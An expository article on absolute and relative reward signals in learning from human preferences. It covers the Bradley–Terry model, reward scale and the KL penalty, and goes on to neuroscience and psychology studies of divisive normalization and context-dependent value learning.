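# Relative and Absolute Reward Signals in Learning from Human Preferences

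## What makes a reward signal absolute or relative?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. The rules of a board game determine the reward, but no such rules exist for a helpful answer or a good summary, so developers of language models commonly estimate the reward from people's judgments of the model's output. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

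An estimated reward is absolute if a response's score is meant to have the same meaning regardless of which other responses it is compared with. It is relative if it records only how a response compares with others. The word "relative" is ambiguous, though. It can mean that the scale's zero point is arbitrary, that its unit is arbitrary, or that a response's score depends on the alternatives. The standard reward model in RLHF has an arbitrary zero point, but the score it gives a response does not depend on the alternatives.

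### From human judgments to a trained model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to play Atari games without access to the games' scores, and to move simulated robots. People watched two clips of a system's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its output served as the reward. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because they found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains, and equally useful for learning.

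*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure for language models in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. People then compare this model's responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a single response and returns a numerical score. Finally, the developers train the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The policy is the language model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

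*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) documents all of this for InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and judge the model's output. For each prompt, a labeler ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The ranking data covered about 33,000 prompts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares the resulting reward model to the part of the environment that provides rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers train and control the reward model.

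### The Bradley–Terry model

Getting from "this one is better" to a number takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone in the field starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that an item wins a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write each strength as exp(r), where r is the reward, and the chance that a judge prefers response a to response b for prompt x becomes

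P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50 percent. A gap of 1 gives 73 percent. Christiano and colleagues point to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points likewise predicts how often one will beat the other.

Fitting the model means choosing rewards that make the observed choices probable. For a comparison that response w won and response l lost, the loss is

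−log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)),

and training minimizes its average over the data. A winner to which the model had given a 73 percent chance adds 0.31 to the total, while a winner with a 27 percent chance adds 1.31. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, minimizing this loss moves the predicted win rates toward the win rates in the human data. Economists will recognize the setup: Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies it as a binary logit, the ordinary statistical model of a choice between two options.

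Now add a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x. The constant may be any number, and a different one for each prompt. The gap between two responses becomes

(r(x, a) + c(x)) − (r(x, b) + c(x)) = r(x, a) − r(x, b),

so every predicted preference stays where it was. This is shift invariance: adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. It follows that no quantity of comparisons between answers to the same prompt can reveal c(x). A raw score of 4 is neither good nor bad in itself, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, advises against reading such scores as absolute utilities for exactly this reason. Developers who want a zero point have to choose one. For InstructGPT they adjusted the reward model so that the labelers' own example answers scored 0 on average, a convention of the same sort as measuring mountains from sea level. It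 settles one overall constant and leaves the separate constants for individual prompts wherever training happened to put them.

### The unit of reward is the noise in people's choices

In the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying all rewards by a constant k changes the predicted preferences, so the model is not scale-invariant. Tripling the rewards, for example, turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 3, which raises the predicted probability of preferring the higher-reward response from 73 to 95 percent. The order of the responses stays the same, but we can use preference data to distinguish the two predictions.

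So comparisons do fix a unit, and the unit is an odd one. Solving the formula for the gap gives

r(x, a) − r(x, b) = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of judges who choose a. The right-hand side is the log-odds of the choice. One unit of reward is therefore the gap at which judges pick the better response 73 percent of the time; two units correspond to 88 percent and three to 95. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. If every pair had been equally hard and the labelers had judged independently, each would have picked the favored response about 84 percent of the time, which puts the typical gap at roughly 1.6. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so the figure gives only a sense of the size of the unit.

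The unit is set by convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) obtains the Bradley–Terry model from a wider family by setting the scale of the logistic noise to 1. The model in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) has no such convention and includes a temperature that describes how random people's choices are. Multiplying both the reward weights and the temperature by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so comparisons reveal reward only as a ratio to noise.

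The unit of a reward fitted to human comparisons depends on the judges. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models annotators who have limited attention for each comparison. If they attend equally well to every pair, the fitted reward equals the true reward multiplied by their level of attention. Annotators who are three times as attentive therefore produce rewards three times as large, even if they have the same values and judge the same responses. The unit also depends on the researcher's assumptions about error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs. This assumption raises the reward gap implied by a 90 percent choice rate from 2.2 to 2.8.

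If the judge's choices never err, the learned reward has no fixed unit. Larger gaps between rewards always fit such choices better, so the size of the rewards depends on incidental matters such as when training stops and how strongly it penalizes large outputs. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) calls the scale of a reward learned from comparisons "arbitrary". This need not contradict the log-odds reading, because the judge in most of its experiments was a program that knew the true game score and preferred whichever clip had more of it. Deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to reward scale, so the researchers rescaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they found by trial. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also adjusts for scale, dividing each reward model's gaps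 by the standard deviation of its scores before comparing models.

### What training does with the zero and the unit

A policy trained only to raise its score would drift toward whatever odd responses the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the trained policy π away from a reference policy π₀, which is usually the fine-tuned model from the first phase. The quantity to maximize, for each prompt, is

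average of r(x, y) − β × average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

with both averages taken over the policy's own responses y. The average in the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, and β is its price.

The best policy has a simple form, and a short argument gives it. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another cannot bring any gain. So r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) has to be the same for every response. Solving for π gives

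π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Rawat explains the formula as Bayesian updating: the reference policy is the prior, and the reward, divided by β, is the evidence. Zhao describes the extremes. With a very large β the policy hardly leaves the reference, and as β approaches zero it concentrates on the top-scoring responses.

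For any two responses, the ratio of their probabilities is

π(a | x) / π(b | x) = [π₀(a | x) / π₀(b | x)] × exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / β).

Rewards affect the odds between two responses only through their difference divided by β. Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 2 and 1, and β = 1. The odds in favor of the higher-reward response are exp(1), or about 2.7 to 1, so the policy gives the two responses probabilities of 73 and 27 percent.

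| Change to the example | Rewards | β | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 1 | 1 | 73% and 27% |
| Add 100 to both rewards | 102 and 101 | 1 | 73% and 27% |
| Triple both rewards | 6 and 3 | 1 | 95% and 5% |
| Divide β by 3 instead | 2 and 1 | 1/3 | 95% and 5% |
| Triple the rewards and β | 6 and 3 | 3 | 73% and 27% |

Adding 100 multiplies both numerators and Z(x) by exp(100), so the factor cancels. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when the difference between them depends only on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. This is convenient for RLHF, because the optimal policy does not depend on each prompt's offset, which is the one thing comparisons cannot reveal about its rewards. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) proves the same result for the Thurstone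 and Plackett–Luce models, two other standard models of choice, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves it for a broad class of penalties that includes the KL penalty.

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but only under certain conditions. The result applies to the exact optimum, whereas actual training works from samples. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work centered the rewards at zero to reduce their variance. The result also assumes that each prompt gets one response and one reward. In a game that pays a reward at every step, adding a positive constant to each reward makes longer games worth more, and the best strategy may well be to stall.

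The scale of the reward does affect the trained policy. Multiplying r by k has exactly the same effect as dividing β by k, as the table shows, and *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this fact to make differently scaled reward functions comparable by adjusting β. This matters because the scale comes from the noise in the judges' choices. Suppose two teams of annotators like the same answers, but one team is hurried and the other is careful, so the careful team's choices yield reward gaps three times as wide. With β fixed at 1, the policy trained on the hurried team's choices ends at 73 percent and the policy trained on the careful team's choices ends at 95. The careful team's preferences change the model more, even though nobody decided that they should.

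One remedy is to limit how far the policy can move instead of fixing the penalty weight. *SPO* (2024), which presents a general reinforcement learning method, sets a maximum KL divergence and lets the penalty weight adjust, on the grounds that this is less sensitive to reward scale in practice. In the two-response example, moving from 50–50 to 73–27 produces a divergence of about 0.11. If the maximum is set to that value, the policy stops at 73 percent whether the rewards are 2 and 1 or 6 and 3.

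### Judgment, reward model and normalization

A reward is context-relative if it depends on the other options present or recently seen. A shift-invariant reward need not be relative in this sense. For example, moving the benchmark from which hills are measured changes all their heights equally, so comparisons between them stay the same. When another hill comes into view, a hill's height above the benchmark does not change, though its rank among the visible hills may. A fitted Bradley–Terry reward is like the height, because the reward model takes in the prompt and one response, so its score cannot depend on the competing responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, counts this among the model's limitations.

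An output's reward can come to depend on the alternatives when people judge, when developers fit the reward model, or when the training algorithm normalizes the scores.

At the judging stage, developers choose whether to ask for relative or absolute judgments. InstructGPT's labelers ranked several responses side by side to produce training data, but they rated the overall quality of single responses from 1 to 7 when evaluating the finished model. A ranking is relative, and it may also be context-relative if a terrible fifth answer changes how people order the other four. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the other answers do not affect how people compare any two. InstructGPT's training method split each ranking into pairs and treated each pair as if labelers had not seen the other responses.

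Although a reward model scores one response at a time, the score it learns for one response relative to another can depend on which other pairs the developers happened to collect. Xing points out that some comparisons are hard because the two responses are close in value, and others because an important difference is hard to notice. Both kinds yield choices near 50–50. When attention varies from pair to pair, the choices may fit no single set of scores. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Judges prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C also 60 percent, and B to C 88 percent, because the flaw in C is easy to spot next to B and hard to spot next to A. The majority is correct on every pair, but the best Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A. If the comparisons between A and C are removed, the fit ranks A first.

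It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Xing finds cyclic patterns in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different language models. The patterns go beyond what sampling noise would produce, and no single set of scores can reproduce them. Uneven attention would explain them, but so would differences in taste among voters, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

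Normalization can make the score context-relative even when nothing before it did. Training algorithms commonly convert a reward into an advantage by subtracting a baseline, which may be the average score of other responses to the same prompt. A response that scores 2 then has a positive advantage if the other response scores 1, but a negative advantage if it scores 5. Subtracting a prompt's average does not change the ideal KL-penalized policy, because it only shifts the rewards for that prompt by a constant.

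Unlike a shift, dividing rewards by their spread changes the gaps between them. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (2024) proposes dividing reward gaps by the standard deviation of the scores of all sampled responses to the prompt, so that prompts have a similar influence on training whether their rewards are spread widely or narrowly. If two responses score 2 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the normalized gap is 2. Adding a third response that scores 5 raises the standard deviation to 1.7 and shrinks the normalized gap between the original two to about 0.6, even though their scores have not changed. Dividing by the spread has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by that spread, separately for each prompt. The GRPO algorithm, common in current language-model training, does something similar when it standardizes rewards within a group of samples.

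A signal can therefore change from absolute to relative, or back, between stages, because each stage uses only the output of the previous one. In the Atari experiments with an automated judge, the game score was absolute, since a clip's score didn't depend on the clip it was compared with. The judge reported only which clip had scored more, not by how much. The researchers used many of these comparisons to fit a reward that again gave every moment of play its own number, independent of any other clip. These numbers were no longer points, and their zero and unit were artifacts of the fitting. Normalization then set their mean and spread by reference to the other clips in the collection.

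## Does the brain value an option relative to the others in view?

GRPO divides a reward by the spread of the rewards around it, and this has a close counterpart in neuroscience. Recordings from monkeys and brain scans of people suggest that many neurons that respond to value rescale their activity to fit the context, whereas standard economic theory gives each option a fixed value regardless of what else is on offer. It is much less clear that this rescaling changes people's choices, or that a single formula describes it.

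### Why a neuron might rescale value

A neuron signals by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. Its firing rate is limited, each spike uses energy, and the number of spikes varies at random even when the input stays the same. Suppose a neuron fires between 0 and 100 spikes per second to represent between 0 and 10 drops of juice. On a fixed scale, each drop adds 10 spikes per second. If the juice on offer never exceeds 2 drops, four-fifths of the neuron's range goes unused, and a random error of 10 spikes per second is enough to confuse one drop with two. If the scale stretches to fit the smaller range, each drop adds 50 spikes per second, and the same error amounts to only a fifth of a drop.

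This is the efficient-coding argument, which began in research on the senses. Louie and Glimcher (2012) apply it to value in *Efficient coding and the neural representation of value*. Their clearest sensory example is the fly's compound eye. Some of its neurons respond to contrast, and their response curve matches the contrasts common in the fly's surroundings, so they use every level of activity about equally often. Human vision adapts too, which is why a newspaper looks much the same in sunlight and in a dim room, although far more light reaches the eye in sunlight.

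Rescaling improves precision but makes the firing rate ambiguous. In the juice example, 50 spikes per second stands for 5 drops under the wide scale and 1 drop under the narrow one. Any estimate of the amount from the firing rate must take the scale into account, or it will be wrong.

### Divisive normalization in the parietal cortex

The best-known proposal for how neurons rescale value is divisive normalization, which divides each option's value by the summed value of all the options present. With weights on the options, the formula is

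R_i = R_max × (v_i + β) / (σ + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ).

Here R_i is the firing rate of the neurons that represent option i, and v_i is that option's value. R_max sets the maximum firing rate. The constant β produces some firing even when no option is offered. The constant σ controls how large the total value must be before the division has much effect, and each weight w sets how strongly an option counts toward that total. In *Adaptive neural coding*, Louie, Glimcher and Webb (2015) use a version in which every weight is 1.

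In a small example of the formula, R_max is 100, β is 0, σ is 2, all weights are 1, and options A and B are worth 10 and 8.

| Options | Firing rates for A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A = 10, B = 8 | 50 and 40 | 10 |
| Add a third option worth 5 | 40 and 32 | 8 |
| Double both values | 52.6 and 42.1 | 10.5 |
| Add 10 to both values | 50 and 45 | 5 |

Doubling the values barely changes the gap between A and B, and would not change it at all if σ were zero. Adding 10 to both values halves the gap. Divisive normalization is therefore nearly scale-invariant but far from shift-invariant, whereas the Bradley–Terry model is shift-invariant but sensitive to scale. Adding a new option also changes the gap between A and B under divisive normalization, but does not change a fitted Bradley–Terry reward.

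The main evidence for the formula comes from the lateral intraparietal area, a region of the monkey's parietal cortex that helps direct eye movements. Each neuron there responds to one patch of the visual field and fires when the monkey is about to look at it. In Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), *Reward-value based gain control*, monkeys fixed their gaze on the center of a screen while one, two or three targets appeared, each worth a different amount of water (small, medium or large). The medium target always fell within the recorded neuron's patch, and the other two fell outside it. The seven possible combinations of targets appeared in random order.

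The neurons fired less for the medium target when the other targets were worth more, whereas a code for absolute value would have kept the response the same. When a neuron's own patch was empty, targets elsewhere lowered its firing below the usual resting rate, and more valuable targets lowered it further. Divisive normalization fitted the recordings better than two simpler relative codes, one using the target's share of the total value and the other its difference from the value of the alternatives. A later modelling paper, *Flexible control of representational dynamics in a disinhibition-based model of decision-making*, refitted the average firing rates using only two adjustable numbers and accounted for 96 percent of their variation.

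The fit is impressive, but these neurons also respond to attention, and animals attend to what is valuable. A high-value target on the far side of the screen may lower a neuron's firing because it draws the monkey's attention away. Louie and Glimcher acknowledge that attention and decision are hard to separate in this area, and think the neurons represent both.

Some evidence supports the formula outside the parietal cortex, but only for a minority of cells under particular conditions. In *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, Yamada, Louie and colleagues (2018) recorded 101 neurons in this region, at the front of the brain above the eyes, while two monkeys chose between a guaranteed amount of water and a 50 percent chance of another amount. When the options appeared, 28 percent of the neurons fired more as one option improved and less as the other did.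 Divisive normalization described these relative signals better than three rival formulas and explained about 40 percent of the variation in the neurons' average responses. It did poorly on trials where only one of the two options would pay out.

### Adaptation to the recent range of values

The parietal neurons respond to options shown together on the screen, while other neurons adapt to what has been on offer over the past few minutes. This difference took some time to notice because two early studies of the orbitofrontal cortex seemed to conflict. Tremblay and Schultz found that 40 of 65 reward-sensitive neurons responded differently to the same reward depending on which other reward was available in that block of trials. A middling reward produced strong firing when the alternative was worse and weak firing when it was better. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, however, found neurons that responded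 the same way to one juice whichever other juice was on offer.

Louie and Glimcher attribute the conflict to the order of the trials. Tremblay and Schultz kept the same pair of rewards for a whole block, which gave the neurons time to adapt to it. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed the pairs at random, so the recent past looked much the same on every trial. A later analysis by Padoa-Schioppa supports this reading. Some neurons were recorded while juice offers ranged from 0 to 2 units in value, and others while offers ranged up to 10. Firing changed less with each additional unit when the range was wider, and the top of either range produced about the same firing rate.

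In range normalization, an option's signal depends on where its value falls between the lowest and highest values in the context. This differs from divisive normalization in that neither shifting nor rescaling all the values changes the signal, since both leave the option's relative position the same. But when Kobayashi and colleagues changed the spread of rewards while keeping the average fixed, only about a quarter of orbitofrontal neurons adapted. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* reports that both the neurons and the monkeys' choices adapted only partway, so the wider history of rewards still had an influence.

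Human brain imaging shows a similar pattern, although a scanner measures blood oxygen across many thousands of neurons and cannot show what single cells do. Earlier work found that the brain responds less to each extra dollar of value when the items on offer span a wider range of values. Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, scanned 14 people over three days, with more than 900 trials each, as they chose between money and either a single item or a bundle of two. Bundles are usually worth more than single items. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that tracks how much people value things, activity followed an item's standing among single items, or a bundle's standing among bundles, more closely than its dollar value. Because the two kinds of trial came in random order, the brain must have switched scales from one trial to the next rather than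 adapting slowly over a block.

Neurons can adapt to the range of rewards on offer without changing an animal's preferences. Suppose one group of neurons represents apple juice, another represents grape juice, and each adapts to the range of its own juice. Doubling the range of apple juice would then halve the firing per drop. A monkey that compared only the two firing rates would act as if apple juice had lost half its value. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) tested for this effect and found that changing the range of offers did not change monkeys' preferences between juices. The paper concludes that some later stage of the decision corrects for the adaptation.

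Context does seem to change how sharply animals tell options apart. Zimmermann, Glimcher and Louie (2018), in *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior*, gave two monkeys identical test choices against a background of either similar or widely varying rewards. Both monkeys chose more consistently when the background rewards varied less, as efficient coding predicts. The rate at which they would trade one juice for the other did not change detectably.

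### Does a better third option make choices worse?

Divisive normalization predicts that adding a third option makes choices between the first two less accurate, which economists would find surprising. The third option never changes which of the first two has the higher firing rate, because the formula divides both by the same number. But it shrinks the gap between them, and firing rates are noisy. In the table above, a third option worth 5 narrows the gap between A and B from 10 spikes to 8. If each rate carries a random error with a standard deviation of 10 spikes, a chooser who compares the two rates will prefer A to B about 76 percent of the time without the third option and 71 percent of the time with it. The effect grows with the value of the third option.

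This would violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that adding a third option does not change the relative preference between the first two. Range normalization predicts the opposite effect. With options worth 10, 8 and 0, the gap between the best two covers a fifth of the range. If the worst option rises to 5, the same gap covers two-fifths, which should make the choice easier. So the direction of the effect, if there is one, helps distinguish the theories.

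In 2013 Louie's group reported that monkeys, and people choosing between snack foods, chose worse between two options when a third was more valuable, as divisive normalization predicts. The human experiment had 40 participants, according to Dean (2022), *Choice Set Effects*. A year later Chau's group reported the opposite in a brain-scanning study of 21 people. Participants chose between two colored rectangles, whose color and angle showed the size of a reward and the chance of winning it. A third rectangle appeared with them, and after a tenth of a second a colored frame marked it as unavailable. People chose better when this distractor was valuable. Chau's group proposed that neurons representing the options excite a shared pool of inhibitory neurons. A valuable distractor would increase the inhibition, which would slow the decision and make it less vulnerable to noise.

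*Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* (Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp, 2018) tested for both effects using Chau's task, in four experiments with 147 people, and found neither. The distractor's value did not reliably affect which of the two available options people preferred. It did affect overall accuracy, because people sometimes tried to choose a valuable distractor even though it was unavailable, or ran out of time. Suppose someone picks the better option 70 times in 100 and the worse one 30 times. If a distractor takes a tenth of the choices from each option, the counts fall to 63 and 27. Overall accuracy has dropped, but the preference between the two available options is still 70 to 30, so IIA is not violated.

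Gluth and his coauthors attribute this to attention. In an eye-tracking experiment, 23 participants looked longer at more valuable distractors, and their looking time accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. People also chose the distractor more often under time pressure. Those given 1.5 seconds to decide chose it on 5.8 percent of trials, compared with 0.9 percent for those given six seconds.

That left Louie's snack experiment, which used a different task. Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020) repeated it in *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives* and analyzed data from 102 people. The third snack's value had almost no effect. With the trials divided in one way Louie had suggested, people picked the better of the two main snacks 70.3 percent of the time when the third was valuable and 70.4 percent when it was not. An eye-tracking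 version with 37 people also found no effect. A lack of data is an unlikely explanation, because the main regression detected the effect 87 percent of the time in simulations of choosers who did use divisive normalization. That figure depends on how strong the simulated normalization was.

The replication also revealed a problem in the original analysis. Louie's group had measured the third option's value as a fraction of the average value of the other two. Since the third option was always the worst, this fraction could be high only when the better two were close to it, and therefore close to each other. So trials with a "high-value" third option were more likely to be hard choices anyway. When Gluth's team simulated choosers without any divisive normalization, a simple comparison based on this fraction still showed a significant effect 27 percent of the time.

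Chau, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making*, answered that both effects are real but depend on how hard the choice is. They reanalyzed data from their original 21 participants and 44 of Gluth's, and added new data from Hong Kong. On hard choices, where the two available options were close in value, a better distractor went with better choices. On easy choices, this benefit faded or reversed. They explain the pattern with a model in which two processes race to make the decision. A good distractor helps the process that works by mutual inhibition and hurts the one that works by divisive normalization. The explanation is plausible, but Gluth's team had concluded from much the same data that the positive effect was a statistical artifact, so the result probably depends a good deal on the choice of regression.

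More informative new data come from *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* (Kohl, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with Chau's reanalysis. The researchers tested 31 people and again found that better distractors helped on hard choices and hurt on easy ones. Each effect was about half the standard deviation across people. They then used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the parietal cortex near the area where Louie had recorded in monkeys. If that region produces the harmful effect, disrupting it should let the helpful effect show through. It did, but only when the distractor appeared on the side opposite the stimulated half of the brain, which is the side that region mostly handles. Pulses to a nearby control region made no such difference.

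Earlier lesion studies are consistent with this. Chau and colleagues note that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex increases the impact of divisive normalization on decisions, which suggests that the harmful effect arises in another region. But the stimulation result is fragile. The key statistical test gave a p-value of 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and there were too few trials to check whether the change came from the easy choices, as the two-process model predicts.

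A third option might distort a choice because it is in view at the time, or because people saw it earlier and it affected their estimates of the other options. *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* (Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos, 2025) separated these two possibilities with 30 people in a laboratory and 68 online. In each of 48 rounds, participants learned the values of three colored coins, reported what they thought each was worth, and then chose between two or three of them. The best coin was always worth 5 more than the second best. The worst was worth either 18 or 40, while the other two were worth between 45 and 55.

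Choices between the two better coins were the same whether or not the worst coin was on the screen. The worst coin had already affected the values people reported before they made any choices. When it was worth 40, people gave lower estimates for both better coins, as divisive normalization predicts and range normalization does not. But the difference between the two estimates shrank only slightly on average, and for many participants it grew, which divisive normalization cannot explain. The researchers propose instead that people build up values by repeatedly comparing pairs of options, with some randomness in each comparison. This experiment provides little evidence about one-off choices between familiar snacks, where people have no chance to learn values in a particular context.

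Neural value signals adapt to context. This is well established, with evidence from several brain regions, two species and more than one kind of measurement. But the case for divisive normalization as a general account of choice is weak. Its best support comes from parietal neurons. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the evidence for it in the brain's main valuation system as scant and reports that it poorly fits the values people learn by trial and error. The largest direct test did not find the behavioral effect that normalization predicts. Chau's two-process model may still support a limited role for it in easy choices. Summerfield and Dumbalska (2020), commenting on the failed replication, considered the question unresolved, and the later experiments have not settled it.

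### An efficient code is not a statement of what people want

Even if divisive normalization did explain human choice, it would not follow that a reward learned from human judgments should work the same way.

The efficient-coding argument is about how to send a signal through a noisy channel using few resources. Glimcher (2022) argues that many inconsistencies in human choice are by-products of an efficient code. In the earlier example, a person picks the worse option 29 percent of the time instead of 24 percent because a good third option is in view. On this account, the person likes the worse option no more than before, and the extra mistakes result from saving spikes. A developer who wanted to give people what they value would have no reason to reproduce these mistakes. A computer that stores a reward as an ordinary number also doesn't face a limit on spikes per second.

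When monkeys chose between juices, their orbitofrontal neurons changed how strongly they responded to each drop, but the monkeys kept trading one juice for another at the same rate. If we had inferred the monkeys' preferences from those neurons without correcting for the change in scale, we would have got them wrong.

The formula also discards information that a description of what someone wants should include. With the settings used in the table, options worth 10 and 8 produce firing rates of 50 and 40, while options worth 1,000 and 800 produce rates of about 55 and 44. Someone who saw only the firing rates could tell which option was better in each pair, but could hardly tell that the second pair was worth a hundred times as much. Divisive normalization takes the original values as inputs, so it assumes that each option has a value that does not depend on the alternatives. If the theory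 is right, that value is closer than the firing rate to what the person wants.

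## What happens when values learned in one setting are used in another?

Relative values are enough to choose among options that were learned about together. Someone who knows that the chicken is the best dish at one restaurant and the fish is the worst dish at another can order well at both. If a third restaurant serves only those two dishes, that person may choose wrongly, because the worst dish at an excellent restaurant can be better than the best dish at a poor one.

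Psychologists use a transfer test to find out whether people learn absolute or relative values. People first learn about options in fixed groups, usually pairs, by choosing repeatedly and seeing what they win. They then choose between options from different groups, usually without feedback so that they can't learn the answers as they go. Someone who has learned absolute values should do well in both stages, while someone who has learned only which option was better in each pair will do well in the first stage but make predictable mistakes in the second.

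### Choosing between options from different pairs

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, ran a test of this kind with 60 people. On each trial of the learning phase, participants picked one of two abstract symbols. The eight symbols always appeared in the same four pairs. In one pair, both symbols could pay 1 euro, but one did so 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. Another pair paid 10 cents with the same probabilities. The remaining two pairs worked the same way with losses of 1 euro or 10 cents, so the better symbol was the one that lost less often. After the learning phase, participants chose between symbols in all 28 possible pairings.

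The better 10-cent symbol paid 7.5 cents on average, and the worse 1-euro symbol paid 25 cents. Yet across all the pairings in which each symbol appeared, people chose the 10-cent symbol 71 percent of the time and the 1-euro symbol only 41 percent of the time. They also chose the 10-cent symbol more often when they had to choose between the two directly. People even chose the better symbol of the 10-cent loss pair, which lost 2.5 cents on average, more often than the worse symbol of the 10-cent gain pair, which won 2.5 cents.

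Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalyzed later data from 800 people across eight versions of a task. People chose between an option worth 2.5 points on average, which had been the worse of its original pair, and one worth 0.75, which had been the better of its pair. They chose the more valuable option only 42 percent of the time, which is below chance.

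### A weighted sum of absolute and relative reward

Bavard's group compared several models of how people learn. In each, a person keeps an estimate of every symbol's value and moves it part of the way toward each new reward. The models differ mainly in what counts as the reward.

In the absolute model, the reward is the amount of money. In the relative model, the better outcome in a pair counts as 1 and the worse outcome as 0, so winning a euro, winning 10 cents and avoiding a loss all count as 1. Multiplying a pair's payoffs by ten makes no difference to this reward. Neither does subtracting a euro from both outcomes of the 1-euro gain pair, which turns it into the 1-euro loss pair. The hybrid model mixes the two rewards:

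hybrid reward = ω × relative reward + (1 − ω) × absolute reward.

The weight ω differs from person to person and can range from 0, where the hybrid is the absolute model, to 1, where it is the relative model. When the researchers fitted the hybrid to the transfer choices, the average weight was 0.50. The table shows the average reward each symbol would earn with that weight, counting money in euros.

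| Symbol | Absolute reward | Relative reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better, wins 1 euro | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Worse, wins 1 euro | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Better, wins 10 cents | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Worse, wins 10 cents | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Better, loses 10 cents | −0.025 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Worse, loses 10 cents | −0.075 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Better, loses 1 euro | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
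| Worse, loses 1 euro | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The hybrid model values the better 10-cent symbol more than the worse 1-euro symbol, as people did. Only a little relative reward is needed to produce this mistake, since any ω above 0.26 is enough. But the hybrid still values the better 1-euro symbol well above the better 10-cent symbol, whereas the relative model values them equally.

The hybrid model fitted people's choices best overall, even on a measure that penalized it for having an extra adjustable number. Because the rewards in the 10-cent pairs are so close together, the absolute model predicted that people would learn the 1-euro pairs much better. People did learn the 1-euro pairs better, but by less than predicted. The relative model underestimated this difference, and it wrongly predicted that neither the amount of money nor whether it was gained or lost would affect the transfer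 choices.

The transfer test also ruled out two other explanations. The first is that a euro feels less than ten times as good as 10 cents. A model built on this idea fitted the learning phase as well as the hybrid did, but it cannot explain why people would prefer a symbol that loses money to one that wins it. The second is that people remember absolute values and rescale them only when they choose. If so, they would have chosen correctly between newly paired symbols, because they would have had the correct absolute value of each. Their mistakes suggest that context had already affected what they learned. The monkeys' preferences between juices, by contrast, had not shifted with the range on offer.

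Relative learning had a benefit as well as a drawback. The average rewards of the two 10-cent gain symbols differ by 0.05 on the absolute scale but by 0.5 on the relative scale, so the better symbol is much easier to identify on the relative scale. People with a higher ω did better on the 10-cent pairs during learning, where ω accounted for 19 percent of the variation in accuracy, but worse in the transfer test, where it accounted for 42 percent.

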